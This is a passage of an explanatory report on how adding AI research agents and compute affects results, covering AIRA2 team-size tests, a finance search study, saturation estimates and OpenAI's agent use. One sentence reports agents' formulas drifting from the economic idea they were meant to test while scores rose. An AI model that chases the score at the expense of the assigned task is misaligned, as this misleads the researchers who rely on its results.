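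A fairer comparison holds chip-hours constant. Eight agents working for 3 hours use as much compute as one agent working for 24, and they ranked 3.1 points higher. The gap grew to 5.2 points at 96 chip-hours and 7.5 at 144. Every team was tested on the same 30 competitions, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but each average in the table has a standard error of more than 3 points, so even the largest gap is only suggestive.

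The advantage depended on the agents sharing a common pool. Eight agents working without it levelled off at about the same rank as a single agent and ended at 65.2 after 72 hours.

The researchers fitted a formula for the percentile rank of N agents that work for t hours:

rank = 100 × g/(g + 1)

g = 0.973 × log(2.631 × t + 1) × log(4.854 × N + 1)

The logarithms are to base 10. When chip-hours are fixed, adding agents leaves fewer hours for each, so one logarithm rises as the other falls. Their product is greatest when the two are about equal, so the best number of agents grows with the square root of the chip-hours. The next table applies the formula to 144 chip-hours.

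| Agents | Hours each | Predicted percentile rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 65.8 |
| 4 | 36 | 71.6 |
| 9 | 16 | 72.4 |
| 36 | 4 | 69.9 |
| 144 | 1 | 60.8 |

Plans with four to nine agents do about equally well, but extreme plans do worse. The last two rows are extrapolations, because the largest team tested had eight agents. The square-root rule comes partly from the researchers' choice of formula, which treats agents and hours the same way. Another formula might fit the results equally well and give a different rule.

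### Breadth and depth in financial research

Agents can use a fixed number of experiments to refine one idea or to start several. *From Search to Research* (Deng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 50 finance problems. Agents wrote formulas that rank Chinese shares by expected return and tested them on prices from 2013 to mid-2024. The researchers then scored the formulas on prices from the following two years.

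One approach was a single search of ten rounds, each building on the last. The other was five independent searches of two rounds each, after which the researchers chose the formula that did best on the earlier prices.

| Model | Score with one search of ten rounds | Score with five searches of two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83.4 | 89.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 68.0 | 73.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 56.0 | 61.6 |

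Five short searches beat one long search with all three models, but they probably cost more. In the ten-round searches, each of the first three rounds cost about twice as much as a later one. At that rate, five short searches would cost roughly 50% to 70% more than one long search.

As the searches continued from the sixth round to the tenth, the formulas from seven of the nine models in the main experiment also drifted further from the economic idea that the agent was supposed to test, even though most of the overall scores rose.

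Independent searches helped here but not in the Kaggle competitions. One likely reason is that a competition entry improves through many successive steps, while a short formula depends more on where the agent starts. Deng and colleagues found some evidence for this when they had two models share a ten-round search. The score was 76.4 when the stronger model ran the first three rounds and the weaker one ran the other seven. It was 72.3 when the weaker model ran the first three, even though the stronger model then ran more of the rounds.

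The agents in this study trained no models, so it provides no evidence about how small a training run can be or whether results from small models transfer to large ones. It can still inform decisions about how to organise a search.

### Adding agents and adding compute

These comparisons change different things, and only some of the differences bear on the saturation point.

| Comparison | Number of agents | Compute for experiments | Agent time per unit of compute |
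|---|---|---|---|
| AIRA2 over equal hours | 1 to 8 | rises eightfold | constant |
| AIRA2 over equal chip-hours | 1 to 8 | fixed | constant |
| A test for the saturation point | rises | fixed | rises |

When eight agents replace one at equal chip-hours, each works for an eighth of the time, so total agent labour stays the same. The result therefore shows how to arrange a fixed amount of labour. AIRA2 as built can't be used to measure how much labour a given amount of compute can support, because every agent has its own chip.

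*AutoScientists* comes closer, since it held compute equal for experiments, though not for reasoning. But it compared different systems, and finding a saturation point requires testing several team sizes of the same system. A direct test could have 1, 4, 16 and 64 copies of an agent share the same eight chips for three days, with hidden and consistent scoring. Repeating the test with smaller and larger runs would show how the answer depends on run size.

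Autoresearch gives a rough idea of what such a test might find. Its 700 runs in two days amount to one every four minutes, so a single agent kept the machine busy nearly all the time. A second agent on the same machine could have contributed better ideas but few additional runs. The predicted saturation point for a group that adopts every good idea was therefore about one agent per eight chips.

Larger runs would let each agent use more chips. An agent that could manage 350 runs a day, whatever their size, could keep about 210 H100s busy with 24-layer runs, which take about 14 chip-hours each. That figure would be lower if agents spent longer planning larger runs. Even so, a company would probably need few agents to fill its chips with experiments.

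### What agents do at OpenAI

Research in a company is messier than a search for the best score on one measure. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI described how its researchers use agents. Agents finished 46% of the research tasks people gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

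The high success rate on training runs matters most for the experiment budget, because stopping a failing run early frees compute for other experiments.

Spending on agents has risen quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. By the November report, the median was $2,400 a day, and Udinmwen puts the highest spending at $23,000 a day. These figures are based on list prices, so OpenAI's own costs may be lower.

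Mink notes in the newsletter The Rundown AI that it is hard to tell how much agents contributed to the record number of experiments per researcher, because OpenAI's compute has grown too. AIRA2's comparison over equal hours has the same problem. People still set the priorities and judge the results, according to OpenAI's September report, and their time may limit progress before compute does. To separate these limits, OpenAI could compare teams with the same compute for experiments but different budgets for agents, and count how many of each team's findings still hold in larger runs.
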